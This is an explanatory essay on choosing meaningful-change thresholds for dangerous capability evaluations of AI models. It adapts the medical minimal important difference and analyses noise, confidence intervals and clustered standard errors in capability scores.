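# Setting Meaningful-Change Thresholds for Dangerous Capability Evaluations

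## The decision a change threshold serves

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Developers and outside evaluators run these tests on new models, and the scores inform decisions about training, safeguards and release. Suppose a company tests its models with questions on troubleshooting laboratory work with dangerous viruses. Its last model answered 52% correctly and its new one answers 58%. The company must decide whether to release the new model, order more testing, add safeguards or hold the model back. The six-point increase might be due to chance, or it might be a real improvement that wouldn't help an attacker. It might also be the first sign that the new model can help an attacker in a way the old one could not.

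The change threshold is the smallest change in a score that should alter such a decision. It closely resembles the minimal important difference in medicine, which is the smallest change in a score that patients, or people speaking for them, consider important.

### What the score stands for

Developers find a rise from 52% to 58% through a relative capability assessment, which compares a new model with one they have already tested. If the new model is no more capable than a model they judged safe, they take that as evidence that the risk is acceptable. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also describes two more demanding methods. A bottleneck assessment tests one skill that experts believe is an obstacle for attackers, such as hands-on lab work. In a threat simulation, people work through a long stretch of an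 attack scenario, some with the model and some without. Relative assessments take days and are mostly automated. Bottleneck assessments can take a couple of weeks, and simulations take so many resources that the Forum doubts developers can run one for every model.

A score of 58% describes how a model performed on a particular set of questions, with a particular amount of effort put into drawing out its abilities. Inferring harm from that score is a separate step. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a success proves only that the model can do at least that much. They note that a model that scores 60% on a set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, but that real attacks do not come from the set. A low score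 also does not show that the model lacks the skill. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw in an early test and 71% once other researchers gave it better tools and prompting.

Developers connect the inference to action through safety frameworks, which are public documents that name capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or a law calls for stronger safeguards or a different decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, a model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the evidence and may recommend approving the release, testing further or strengthening protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leadership makes the decision. GovAI's *Anthropic’s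 RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### Real, important, or over the line

People often conflate three questions about a six-point rise: whether it is real, whether it is large enough to matter, and whether the model has passed a capability threshold. Each requires different evidence. To judge whether the rise is real, an analyst needs to know how much scores vary between repeated runs, but doesn't need to know any virology. Whether it matters depends on what the extra correct answers would let someone do, which repeated testing can't show. Whether the model has passed a capability threshold depends on the level it has reached, here 58%, rather than on the size of the rise. A model can cross the threshold with a tiny rise if its predecessor was just below it, while another can gain twenty points and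 remain far short.

A change in score can be real but trivial. Suppose the virus test has 50,000 questions and the score rises from 52% to 53%. Chance would very rarely produce a one-point gap on that many questions. But if the 500 extra correct answers concern facts in any undergraduate textbook, an attacker has gained nothing and no decision should change. The 2026 guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises people who plan tests to size them to detect "the smallest change that would alter the engineering decision", since a test built to find smaller gains uses its budget to detect differences that would not affect the decision.

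Evaluations also often miss important changes. HarmBench is a widely cited set of 400 prompts that try to draw harmful answers out of a model. Suppose one model answers unsafely 1% of the time and another 0.5% of the time, for an expected four and two unsafe answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) puts the chance that a comparison on HarmBench will detect this difference at 18.7%. The best of the eight test suites in that analysis reached 59.3%, and reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model. Testers using these suites would therefore usually have a substantial chance of missing a doubling of the harm rate from 0.5% to 1%, and with HarmBench they would miss it most of the time. The suites measure harmful answers rather than capability, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare success, such as a model completing a whole cyberattack unaided.

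The right change threshold depends on how close the model already is to the capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum says that when a model is far below the capability threshold, developers may accept a modest rise in performance without a deeper assessment, because even a large measurement error would not bring the model close to it. Near the capability threshold, a small rise may be meaningful progress towards danger. A six-point rise from 52% may therefore call for a different response than a six-point rise from 20%. The Forum adds that many developers may decide in advance how large an increase in performance triggers a fuller assessment, however far off the capability threshold seems. This is effectively a change threshold, though the Forum gives no figures.

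Further evaluation does not always settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic admits that some of its models had clearly approached its thresholds, but it was unsure whether they had passed them. It put the safeguards in place as a precaution.

### Chance and the two ways of being wrong

A difference is *statistically significant* if one at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time, by convention, when nothing had really changed. Statistical significance does not establish whether the difference matters, which is called *practical significance*, and a lack of it does not show that nothing changed.

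A *confidence interval* is more useful, because it gives the range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. Analysts build a 95% interval by a method that, over many repetitions, captures the true difference 95% of the time. If the virus test has 200 questions, the interval around the six-point rise runs from about −4 to +16 points. With 2,000 questions it runs from about 3 to 9. (Both figures treat the two models' results as separate random samples of questions, which is the simplest assumption and not always the best.)

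Now suppose the company has set a change threshold of five points. The interval from the 200-question test contains both zero and five. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), which deals with medical trials, classes a result like this as inconclusive whatever its significance level. A developer who reported it as "no significant change" would be accurate but would mislead most readers. With 2,000 questions, the interval excludes zero, so the rise is very probably real, but the interval still contains five, so it remains unclear whether the rise is large enough to matter. If the observed rise stayed at six points, the test would need roughly 19,000 questions for the whole interval to lie above five. Few hazardous-skill tests could be that long, so decision-makers will often have to act while the answer is still uncertain.

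Deciding under uncertainty whether to respond to a change risks one of two mistakes. A *false alarm* is a response to a change that was not there or was too small to matter. A *miss* is a failure to respond to a change that mattered. For a given test, lowering the threshold for action increases false alarms and reduces misses, and raising it does the reverse, so reducing both requires more or better data.

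Researchers commonly design a study to have a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists and a 20% chance of missing a real difference of the size it was designed to detect. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that this gets the priorities backwards for dangerous capabilities, because missing a model that pushes an attacker past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. They recommend cutting the chance of a miss to 5%. By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, ten times stricter than usual, on the ground that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. With a fixed number of participants, this stricter level increases the chance of a miss.

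The two recommendations suit different purposes. A researcher adding a claim to the literature can wait for a second study, and a strict standard does little harm in the meantime, but a developer with a release date cannot wait in the same way because releasing the model has consequences. Vaccaro and colleagues' recommendation is the better one for the release decision, at least where the developer can manage the response to a false alarm.

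### Decisions about scaling and decisions about release

Scaling decisions are internal to the company and cover whether to continue training, start a larger run, or pay for a more expensive assessment. Deployment decisions cover who gets the model and on what terms. The same evaluation score can inform both kinds of decision.

OpenAI faced this situation in August 2026 with Astra, a model in development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that recent test results and expert assessments meant it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Although it had not established that Astra had reached that level, it tightened security, paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and increased testing of the safeguards a release would need. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical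 capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI was responding both to the Astra results and to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It estimated that its new monitoring added overhead of roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

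An extra week of testing costs far less than halting a training run, so under elementary decision theory the two should not share a change threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the rise is dangerous, *L* the harm that a response would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of responding. Responding is worthwhile when *p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*L*. If the harm is 100 units and further testing costs one unit, a 1% probability of danger justifies the testing. A delay that averts the same harm but costs 30 units needs a probability of 30%. Since a larger rise normally makes danger more probable, the company reaches 1% at a smaller rise than it reaches 30%. It might order a bottleneck assessment after a rise of three points but postpone a release only after a rise of ten. These numbers are invented, but whenever two responses would avert similar harm, the more costly one should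 have the higher threshold.

Further testing averts harm only if it finds the danger and the company then acts, so *L* should be smaller for a weak follow-up test than for a good one. *C* depends partly on how easily the response can be reversed. A company that restricts access for two weeks and finds nothing wrong can lift the restriction, having lost only those two weeks, but a cancelled training run may be much harder to recover. Responses with a small *C* still add up if they are frequent. If the change threshold is so low that nearly every new model exceeds it, the company might as well give every model the fuller assessment instead of using the score to decide.

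Releases also differ in how easily they can be reversed. The Frontier Model Forum observes that a developer who can quickly modify a deployment can gather evidence while keeping the option to intervene. The Forum limits this to risks that grow gradually; withdrawing a model helps little after a sudden and severe harm.

### How far AI researchers have borrowed from medicine

Machine-learning researchers have recently begun to use a few parts of the statistical half of the clinical approach. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) adapted the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. The index divides the change by the standard error of the difference, and a result beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as reliable. Cacioli put 2,000 general-knowledge and reasoning questions to successive versions of two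 small models, ten times each. The average score rose by 1.6 points between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but 11.0% of the questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably got worse. According to Cacioli, no earlier machine-learning study had used clinical methods of detecting change to compare model versions. The index distinguishes change from noise but does not measure whether a change is important.

To judge whether a change is important, researchers have mostly offered either a principle or a round number. Under the trial guidelines, investigators should choose their own thresholds of practical significance before they analyse their data. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) treats two model versions as practically equivalent on a question when the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within a set margin. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) flags any two reported scores for the same model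 and test that differ by more than 5% of the scale, whatever the metric. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026) sets no universal margin because the tolerable change depends on the application.

The closest thing to a published change threshold for dangerous capabilities is in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by a team working largely at Amazon. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the tools they already had. A 2025 review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, had criticised one framework for using "material uplift" as its test without defining "material". The 2026 paper defines it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its study, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans with or without a model, and experts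 graded the plans without knowing which had been written with one. Uplift counted as material if the improvement on some measure was statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's range, both for plans written from scratch and for revisions of existing plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the developers added safeguards and retested before wider release.

This rule separates whether a change is real from whether it is important, and the team fixed it before seeing the results. But the paper's main text doesn't explain why the threshold is 10% rather than 5% or 20%. On a scale from 0 to 100, a rise from 52 to 58 would fall short of Gupta and colleagues' 10% threshold but exceed the 5% threshold in *Evaluation Cards*, which is meant to flag inconsistent reporting rather than danger. In medicine, a minimal important difference is a change in score whose importance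 is supported by evidence from outside the test. Nobody appears to have published one for any dangerous capability evaluation.

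## How medicine decides that a change matters

Medical researchers have long had trouble interpreting changes in questionnaire scores, as AI developers do with capability tests. If a patient's score on a pain or fatigue questionnaire goes from 52 before treatment to 58 afterwards, the doctor can't tell from the numbers alone whether the patient's life has improved. In 1989 Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt proposed a standard for judging such changes, the minimal clinically important difference.

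The minimal clinically important difference is the smallest difference that patients perceive as beneficial and that would call for a change in their treatment, assuming no troublesome side effects and no excessive cost. *How is the minimal clinically important difference established* (Mouelhi, Jouve and colleagues, 2020) quotes this definition in full.

Because of the second condition, the minimal important difference (MID) marks a point where a decision should change, as the change threshold does. But Jaeschke and his co-authors deliberately left out cost, which a developer's change threshold has to take into account. An MID for a capability test would therefore show only how large a rise has to be to matter at all.

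Later writers adjusted the definition. In *How a well-grounded minimal important difference can enhance transparency of labelling claims*, Brożek, Guyatt and Schünemann (2006) require the judgement to come from informed patients, or from informed proxies if patients cannot decide or prefer not to. They count harm as well as benefit, and the difference need only lead someone to consider changing treatment. Many researchers also dropped the word "clinically" to keep attention on the patient's view. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, uses the term "meaningful score difference".

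Brożek and colleagues conclude that nobody can estimate a MID for an outcome, such as a lung-function reading, that is remote from anything patients care about. A multiple-choice virology test has a similar problem, because a correct answer doesn't harm anyone by itself.

### One patient or a whole group

A 2 mm Hg fall in blood pressure is trivial in one person and within measurement error, but the same average fall across a population prevents strokes. Brożek and colleagues use this example to distinguish a change within one patient from a difference between group averages, and they add that an average can hide very different individual results.

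Suppose patients regard a gain of 10 points as important, and a treatment raises scores by 5 points on average. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average. If individual gains follow a bell curve with an SD of 2 points, fewer than 1 in 100 patients gain at least 10 points. If the SD is 15 points, about 37 in 100 do. The average gain falls short of the MID in both cases, even though the treatment helped more than a third of the patients in the second. Brożek and colleagues therefore want trials to report both the threshold and the share of patients who reached it. Trials of AI assistance need the same reporting, since a small average gain may come from a few participants who gained a great deal.

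Methodologists still disagree about whether a threshold for individual change can also be used to judge a difference between groups. The FDA allows this use if the threshold is about the same for patients who start at different scores.

### Finding the threshold with an anchor

An anchor is an outside measure whose meaning is already clear. Researchers compare it with the score to learn how much a change in the score matters. The usual anchor is a global rating of change, in which patients say at the end of the study whether they are much better, a little better, about the same, a little worse or much worse. Other studies use a doctor's rating of how active the patient is, or events such as job loss and death.

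Before using an anchor, researchers should check that it correlates with the score. The customary minimum is about 0.3. If the correlation is weaker, patients who call themselves "a little better" have score changes much like everyone else's, so their average change is a poor guide to the threshold. Researchers must also decide which answers count as a minimal change. Most use "a little better", but on a seven-point scale some also include the next answer up, which raises the threshold.

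In the invented data below, twenty patients complete a questionnaire before and after treatment. Scores range from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Answer to the anchor question | Patients | Changes in score | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same | 10 | −8, −5, −2, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 | 1 |
| A little better | 6 | 3, 6, 7, 9, 11, 12 | 8 |
| Much better | 4 | 10, 14, 17, 19 | 15 |

If the three answers are coded as 0, 1 and 2, their correlation with the change in score is 0.80, which is higher than real anchors usually reach.

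The most common procedure takes the mean change among patients who chose the smallest improvement, which here gives a MID of 8 points. A variant subtracts the mean change among patients who reported no change, to remove drift that would have happened anyway, and gives 8 − 1 = 7 points.

Another procedure treats the score as a diagnostic test for improvement. The researchers count both "a little better" and "much better" as improved, then try every possible cut-off. For each one they calculate the sensitivity, the share of improved patients whose change reaches the cut-off, and the specificity, the share of other patients whose change falls below it. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for all the cut-offs. A common rule picks the cut-off with the largest sum of sensitivity and specificity. In the invented data that is 6 points,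 where both are 90%. This cut-off misclassifies one patient who felt better after gaining only 3 points and one who gained 10 but felt the same.

The predictive method fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability that a patient with a particular change in score will report an improvement. For these twenty patients the fitted curve is approximately

probability of reporting improvement = 1 / (1 + e^(2.70 − 0.46 × change)).

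The threshold is the change at which this probability equals the share of patients in the study who improved. Half of them improved, so the threshold is just under 6 points, where the curve reaches 50%.

The methods therefore give thresholds of 8, 7, 6 and just under 6 for the same twenty people, and no calculation was wrong. The thresholds differ because the mean describes a typical patient who feels a little better, while the cut-off and the curve estimate the border between feeling better and not.

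### Finding the threshold from the spread of scores

Distribution-based methods need no anchor. They take the threshold from the spread or the measurement error of the scores themselves, so anyone with a set of scores can compute one in minutes. In 2003 Norman, Sloan and Wyrwich proposed half a standard deviation as a general rule and called its universality "remarkable". A rival rule uses one standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical error in a single patient's score:

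SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability).

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between patients. Researchers often estimate it by testing stable patients twice. The standard error of measurement (SEM) ranges from zero, when reliability is 1 and the scores contain no error, to the standard deviation of the scores, when reliability is 0 and the scores are all error.

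A widely used cancer questionnaire, the EORTC QLQ-C30, shows how the two rules work. It has 30 questions grouped into 15 scales, each scored from 0 to 100. *Minimal important differences of EORTC QLQ-C30 for metastatic breast cancer patients* (Kawahara, Taira and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for the global quality of life scale that imply a standard deviation of 22 points and a reliability of about 0.82. Half the standard deviation is 11 points, and the SEM is 22 × √0.18, or about 9.3 points. The two rules give the same answer when reliability is 0.75, because √(1 − 0.75) is one half.

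Neither calculation uses any information about what patients consider important. The half-SD rule also depends on who is in the sample. If a trial enrolled only patients in similar health, the standard deviation might fall from 22 to 12 and the threshold from 11 points to 6, even if patients' views of what change is worthwhile were the same. An AI developer who applied the rule across models would face the same problem, since a sample with many weak models has a wide spread. The SEM is less sensitive to the sample, because the standard deviation and the reliability both fall when patients are more alike, leaving the SEM unchanged as long as the error in each score is the same.

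A threshold of one SEM also guards poorly against chance. A change is the difference between two scores, each with its own error. If those errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a patient whose health has not changed will show a change of at least one SEM, up or down, almost half the time. Researchers who want to guard against noise use stricter thresholds, such as the minimal detectable change.

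In *Responsiveness and minimal important differences for patient reported outcomes*, Revicki, Cella and colleagues (2006) argue that both rules set the threshold too high. Statisticians conventionally call half a standard deviation a moderate effect and 0.2 standard deviations a small one, and Revicki and colleagues doubt that a moderate effect can be the smallest that matters. They put MIDs nearer to 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations, which would be 4.4 to 6.6 points for global quality of life instead of 11.

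### Both methods on one cancer questionnaire

Kawahara and colleagues applied both methods to 154 Japanese patients in a chemotherapy trial for metastatic breast cancer. Every two months for six months, patients answered three questions about how their daily functioning, their concerns and their overall health had changed since treatment began. Doctors rated how active each patient was. To measure a minimal change, the researchers kept patients whose answer was one step from "unchanged" and left out those who had moved further.

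An estimate counted only if the anchor's correlation with the change in score exceeded 0.3 and the estimate lay between 0.2 and 0.8 standard deviations. Each scale needed at least two such estimates. Eight of the 15 scales met this requirement, and the other seven, including nausea and insomnia, received no value.

| Scale | Change over time: better | Change over time: worse | Between groups: better | Between groups: worse | Half SD | One SEM |
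|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global quality of life | 9 | 10 | 11 | 8 | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| Physical function | 7 | 9 | 5 | none | 9.3 | 5.6 |
| Role function | 15 | 17 | 7 | 7 | 13.7 | 11.6 |
| Emotional function | 9 | 7 | none | 5 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Social function | 9 | 12 | none | 7 | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| Fatigue | 7 | 10 | none | 7 | 10.8 | 8.9 |
| Pain | 11 | 11 | 7 | none | 11.7 | 8.8 |
| Appetite loss | 10 | 9 | none | none | 14.7 | 13.5 |

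The first four columns of figures come from anchors, and the last two come from the spread of scores. All figures are in points on the 0–100 scale. "Change over time" applies to one group of patients followed through treatment, and "between groups" applies to a comparison of two treatments.

No single threshold works for the whole questionnaire. Role function, the ability to work and pursue hobbies, has to improve by 15 points to matter, while physical function has to improve by only 7. On five of the eight scales, a decline had to be larger than an improvement before patients called it a small change, and on two it could be smaller. A distribution-based rule can't reflect these differences because it gives the same threshold in both directions. Thresholds were also lower for differences between groups than for changes over time, except for improvement in global quality of life.

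The two methods agree rather well for global quality of life, where the anchors give 8 to 11 points and the two rules give 9.3 and 11. For role function, half a standard deviation is too low for a change over time and nearly twice the anchor value for a difference between groups. A researcher with only the last two columns could not tell on which scale the methods agree.

The agreement is also limited evidence for the half-SD rule as a rough guide, and against the lower range that Revicki and colleagues prefer. Most of the thresholds for change over time lie between 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations, but Kawahara and colleagues had already discarded every estimate below 0.2 or above 0.8, so the anchor-based estimates could not have differed much from the spread-based ones. The estimates are also imprecise because the sample was small.

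In the Japanese trial, a decline in role function had to reach 17 points to matter. Musoro and colleagues had found a threshold of 6 points in mostly European patients with advanced breast cancer, using anchors that clinicians assessed. Kawahara and colleagues suggest that people in different countries may judge their own health differently, though the two studies also used different anchors.

### Why published values disagree

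Between 1989 and 2018, researchers carried out more than 500 anchor-based studies and proposed more than 5,000 minimal important differences (MIDs). These counts come from a systematic review by Carrasco-Labra and colleagues, cited in *Anchor-based minimal important difference values are often sensitive to the distribution* (Vach and Saxer, 2024). MIDs for the same questionnaire often differ widely, partly because of careless choice of anchors.

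*The anchor design of anchor-based method to determine the minimal clinically important* (Zhang, Xi and Huang, 2023) reviewed 340 anchor-based studies and found that almost half had not tested whether the anchor correlated with the score. For the physical summary score of the SF-36, a general health questionnaire, published thresholds ranged from 2 points in arthritis of the leg to 17.4 in a hip disorder. Some of that range must reflect real differences between diseases, but Zhou and colleagues obtained thresholds of 4.1, 5.4 and 9.6 points by three different calculations on the same group of patients with a compressed spinal cord in the neck. Nine of the 28 SF-36 studies used one of the questionnaire's own questions as the anchor, although the anchor is supposed to be an outside measure.

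Small samples are another problem. Ousmen, Touraine and colleagues (2018), in *Distribution- and anchor-based methods to determine the minimally important difference*, looked at 43 anchor-based studies in cancer. In 16 of them, the smallest anchor category had 20 patients or fewer, and one category in one study had seven.

The usual response is to use several anchors and give more weight to the better ones, but experts disagree about which are better. Zhang and colleagues rank objective anchors, such as laboratory results, above patients' own ratings because memory distorts those ratings. Kawahara and colleagues recommend patients' ratings, which picked up early changes that doctors' ratings missed. In medicine, the case for patients' ratings is stronger because the MID is defined by what patients find important, and a laboratory result is only a proxy for that. The argument is weaker for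 dangerous capabilities. Whether a person can now carry out a dangerous task doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it, so an objective anchor would be the natural choice.

The global rating of change is weakened by its reliance on memory. A patient asked to compare today with a day six months ago may report only how they feel today, which the FDA calls present state bias. Researchers can test for this bias by comparing the ratings with scores taken at the start and end. A faithful rating of change should rise with the final score, fall with the starting score, and follow the difference between them more closely than either score alone. Kawahara and colleagues found broadly this pattern. Researchers can also avoid relying on memory by asking patients how severe their symptoms are at the start and again at the end. Someone must then decide whether a move from "severe" to "moderate" is large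 enough to matter.

A threshold may also depend on the patient's starting score. If the MID is 4 points everywhere on a symptom scale, patients should find a fall from 15 to 11 as worthwhile as a fall from 5 to 1. The FDA tells companies to check this and permits different thresholds for different starting scores. It also warns that sorting patients by starting score can itself create a false difference. Patients who score unusually badly at the start have often done so partly by chance, and their scores tend to improve at the second test whatever the treatment does.

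Vach and Saxer raised a more basic objection. They argued that a MID should describe how patients translate a change in score into a feeling of improvement, and should not depend on how well the treatment in the study worked, because otherwise it can't be used to compare treatments. They simulated studies of 123 patients and kept this translation fixed, with half the patients reporting an improvement at a gain of 2.5 points. They varied only the average and spread of the gains, and for each of sixteen combinations they computed six kinds of MID in 1,000 simulated studies.

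Five of the six thresholds varied with the average gain or the spread. With a standard deviation of 2, raising the average gain from 0 to 6 points moved the ROC cut-off and the predictive threshold from below 1 point to above 5, and the mean-change threshold from about 0 to 4. A corrected version of the predictive method moved slightly less, from about 1 to 4.5. Subtracting the change in stable patients mostly removed the dependence on the average gain, but the result then varied with the spread, from 1 to 4 points. Only the gain at which half of patients report an improvement, which Vach and Saxer call MID50, stayed at about 2.5 throughout.

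The twenty invented patients show why. Suppose a better treatment gives larger gains, so that 80% of patients improve, while the logistic curve stays the same. The predictive threshold is now the gain at which the curve reaches 80%, so it rises from just under 6 points to almost 9. The gain at which the curve reaches 50% doesn't change.

Vach and Saxer stop short of recommending MID50. A fixed threshold of 10 points for every questionnaire would also pass their test but would be useless, and there is no special reason to choose 50% over 60%. Still, the three long-used procedures that failed most plainly (mean change, mean difference and the ROC cut-off) account for 89% of the published values based on change scores, so much of the literature has this defect. An AI developer would likewise tend to get a higher mean-change threshold by calibrating on a generation of models that improved a great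 deal than on one that barely improved, even if the same rise in score meant the same thing in both.

### What regulators and methodologists accept

The FDA set out its present approach in draft guidance in April 2023. It prefers evidence from several anchors and expects a range of plausible thresholds instead of one number. It considers an anchor credible if it covers the same aspect of health as the score, is related to the score, and is easy for patients to understand. There must also be good evidence for how large a change on the anchor matters. Patients should complete both measures at about the same time and with the same period in mind. The FDA advises companies to widen the range when the anchor is weakly correlated with the score, or when different anchors or studies give different results.

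The FDA says distribution-based figures are "insufficient to serve as the sole basis" for a threshold because they do not directly consider the patient's view. They remain useful for showing how much scores vary. In 2006, Revicki and colleagues similarly recommended estimating the MID from several anchors, using distribution-based figures as support, and settling on a value or a narrow range. Researchers tend to compute both anchor-based and distribution-based estimates, as in 37 of the 46 cancer studies that Ousmen and colleagues reviewed.

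Once a company has its range, it compares the trial's result with that range. In an FDA example, three anchor analyses put the threshold between 3 and 5 points. If the whole confidence interval for the treatment's effect lies above 5, the average benefit is very probably one that most patients would notice. The company must fix the range before the trial and should base it on data from other patients. The FDA accepts that any threshold will be wrong for some people, since a few will value a smaller change and others will not care about a larger one. It asks companies to consider how to balance these two errors.

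None of this is binding. *Update on FDA's COA Qualification Program* (Reasner, Sekar and Bent, 2026), a presentation from April 2026, still listed only the 2023 draft, although the companion guidance on choosing and developing the measures, FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), had become final the previous October. But the direction is clear enough from FDA's *Public Meeting Discussion Documents* (2025), also a draft, in which the agency asks companies for the correlation between each anchor and the score, the amount of change on the anchor that patients consider meaningful, and the rate at which the proposed threshold misclassifies patients.

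Recommendations differ on what to do when no good anchor exists. Zhang and colleagues would use distribution-based methods if the correlation is below 0.3, and Revicki and colleagues think such methods can then offer some guidance. The FDA instead points to methods based on people's judgements. For instance, patients might read short descriptions of two imaginary patients and say whether the difference between them matters.

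A developer whose capability test has no anchor faces the same choice. Repeated runs would quickly give a standard deviation and an SEM, but they would measure only the noise in the test. The developer could instead ask biosecurity experts to compare descriptions of what an attacker could do with each model. This would be slower, and the experts might well disagree, but they would be judging whether the difference matters.

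## How far a capability score moves without any change in capability

If a developer gives the same 200 virology questions to the same model twice, the two scores will probably differ by a few points. A different set of 200 equally good questions would give another score. Graders also make some mistakes, and the hardware running the model can slightly affect its answers. The developer has to know how much scores vary for these reasons before treating a rise from 52% to 58% as evidence that the model has become more capable.

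### Where the variation comes from

The 200 questions are a sample of those the test's writers could have asked. If the writers happened to pick topics the model knows well, its score will be too high. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise. Chance also operates within a single question, because a language model picks each word partly at random and may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Wang calls this prediction noise, and the two add up:

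total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Repeated runs on the same questions show only the prediction noise. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right every time the developer runs the test, and another gets 52 every time. But Wang points out that a different 100 questions could easily shift either score by five points, so the second model isn't reliably better.

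*Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* gives an idea of the size of data noise. It scored three models on five selections from the same pool of about 2,000 questions on social bias. One model's accuracy on questions about images had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across selections of half the pool and 2.9 points across selections of about an eighth. The selections overlapped, so entirely new questions would probably have produced more variation.

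Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, with both models in each pair answering the same questions. Prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers when it is asked the same question again, usually exceeded data noise, the variation that comes from which questions are in the test. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, prediction noise was typically more than twice as large.

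Graders add noise when they mark similar answers differently. Multiple-choice tests mostly avoid this, but a written plan for a laboratory procedure needs a grader, usually a human expert or another AI model. There is little evidence on how large this noise is. According to Wang's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that the standard errors reported by typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true errors about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones. Wang lists Messing's work among studies of several sources of variation, including prompts and AI judges, so graders probably explain only part of the shortfall.

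The computing environment can affect a score because rounding in the arithmetic can change which word a model picks. Processing more questions at once, which changes the rounding, moved accuracy by at most 0.35 points in the social-bias study. Storing the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7.05 points in five of six combinations of model and test, and raised it by 1.1 points in the sixth. A developer who tested an old model at 4 bits and a new one at 16 could therefore see a six-point rise from that difference alone. These figures come from fairly small models, so they are only a rough guide to how much a leading model's score on a virology test would move.

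### The standard error of one score

The standard error is the typical gap between a measured score and the score the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly,

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a score of 50% on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.25/200), or 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or ±6.9 points. Halving that margin would take 800 questions. When the model answers each question once, this standard error already includes data noise (from which questions were sampled) and prediction noise (from variation in the model's answers to the same question).

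It assumes, however, that the questions are independent, and test writers often ask several about the same protocol or research paper. A model that misunderstands the protocol may get all of them wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for related questions. If every group has *m* questions and results within a group have a correlation of *r*, the usual correction from survey statistics is to multiply the standard error by

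√(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

Suppose the 200 questions come in 40 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group. The multiplier is √2.2, or about 1.48, and the margin grows from ±6.9 to ±10.3 points. The test then provides about as much information as 91 independent questions.

Repeated attempts at one task also form a group. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, warns that treating them as independent makes the standard error too small. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI testing nonprofit METR, shows how often attempts at the same task agree. METR runs each model six times per task. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

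If GPT-5 solves each task in the mixed group half the time, the correlation between two attempts at the same task is two-thirds, and six attempts at one task provide only about as much information as single attempts at 1.4 separate tasks. For 20 such tasks, an analyst who treated the 120 attempts as independent would report a margin of ±8.9 points, but the correct margin is ±18.6. A single attempt per task would have given ±21.9, so the other hundred attempts narrowed the margin by only about three points.

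### Scoring two models on the same questions

A change in score contains the errors of both scores. If the old and new models each answer a separate set of 200 questions, the two variances add, and the margin for the difference is √2 × 6.9, or ±9.8 points. This is why the interval around the six-point rise ran from about −4 to +16.

If both models answer the same questions, an easy selection raises both scores and much of the error cancels. The variance of the difference becomes

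Var = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*,

where σ² is the variance of a result on one question (0.25 for a model that scores 50%) and ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across the questions. With ρ = 0.5 and 200 questions, the variance is 0.00125, the standard error is 3.5 points and the margin is ±6.9. With ρ = 0.8 the margin falls to ±4.4, and a six-point rise would be statistically significant.

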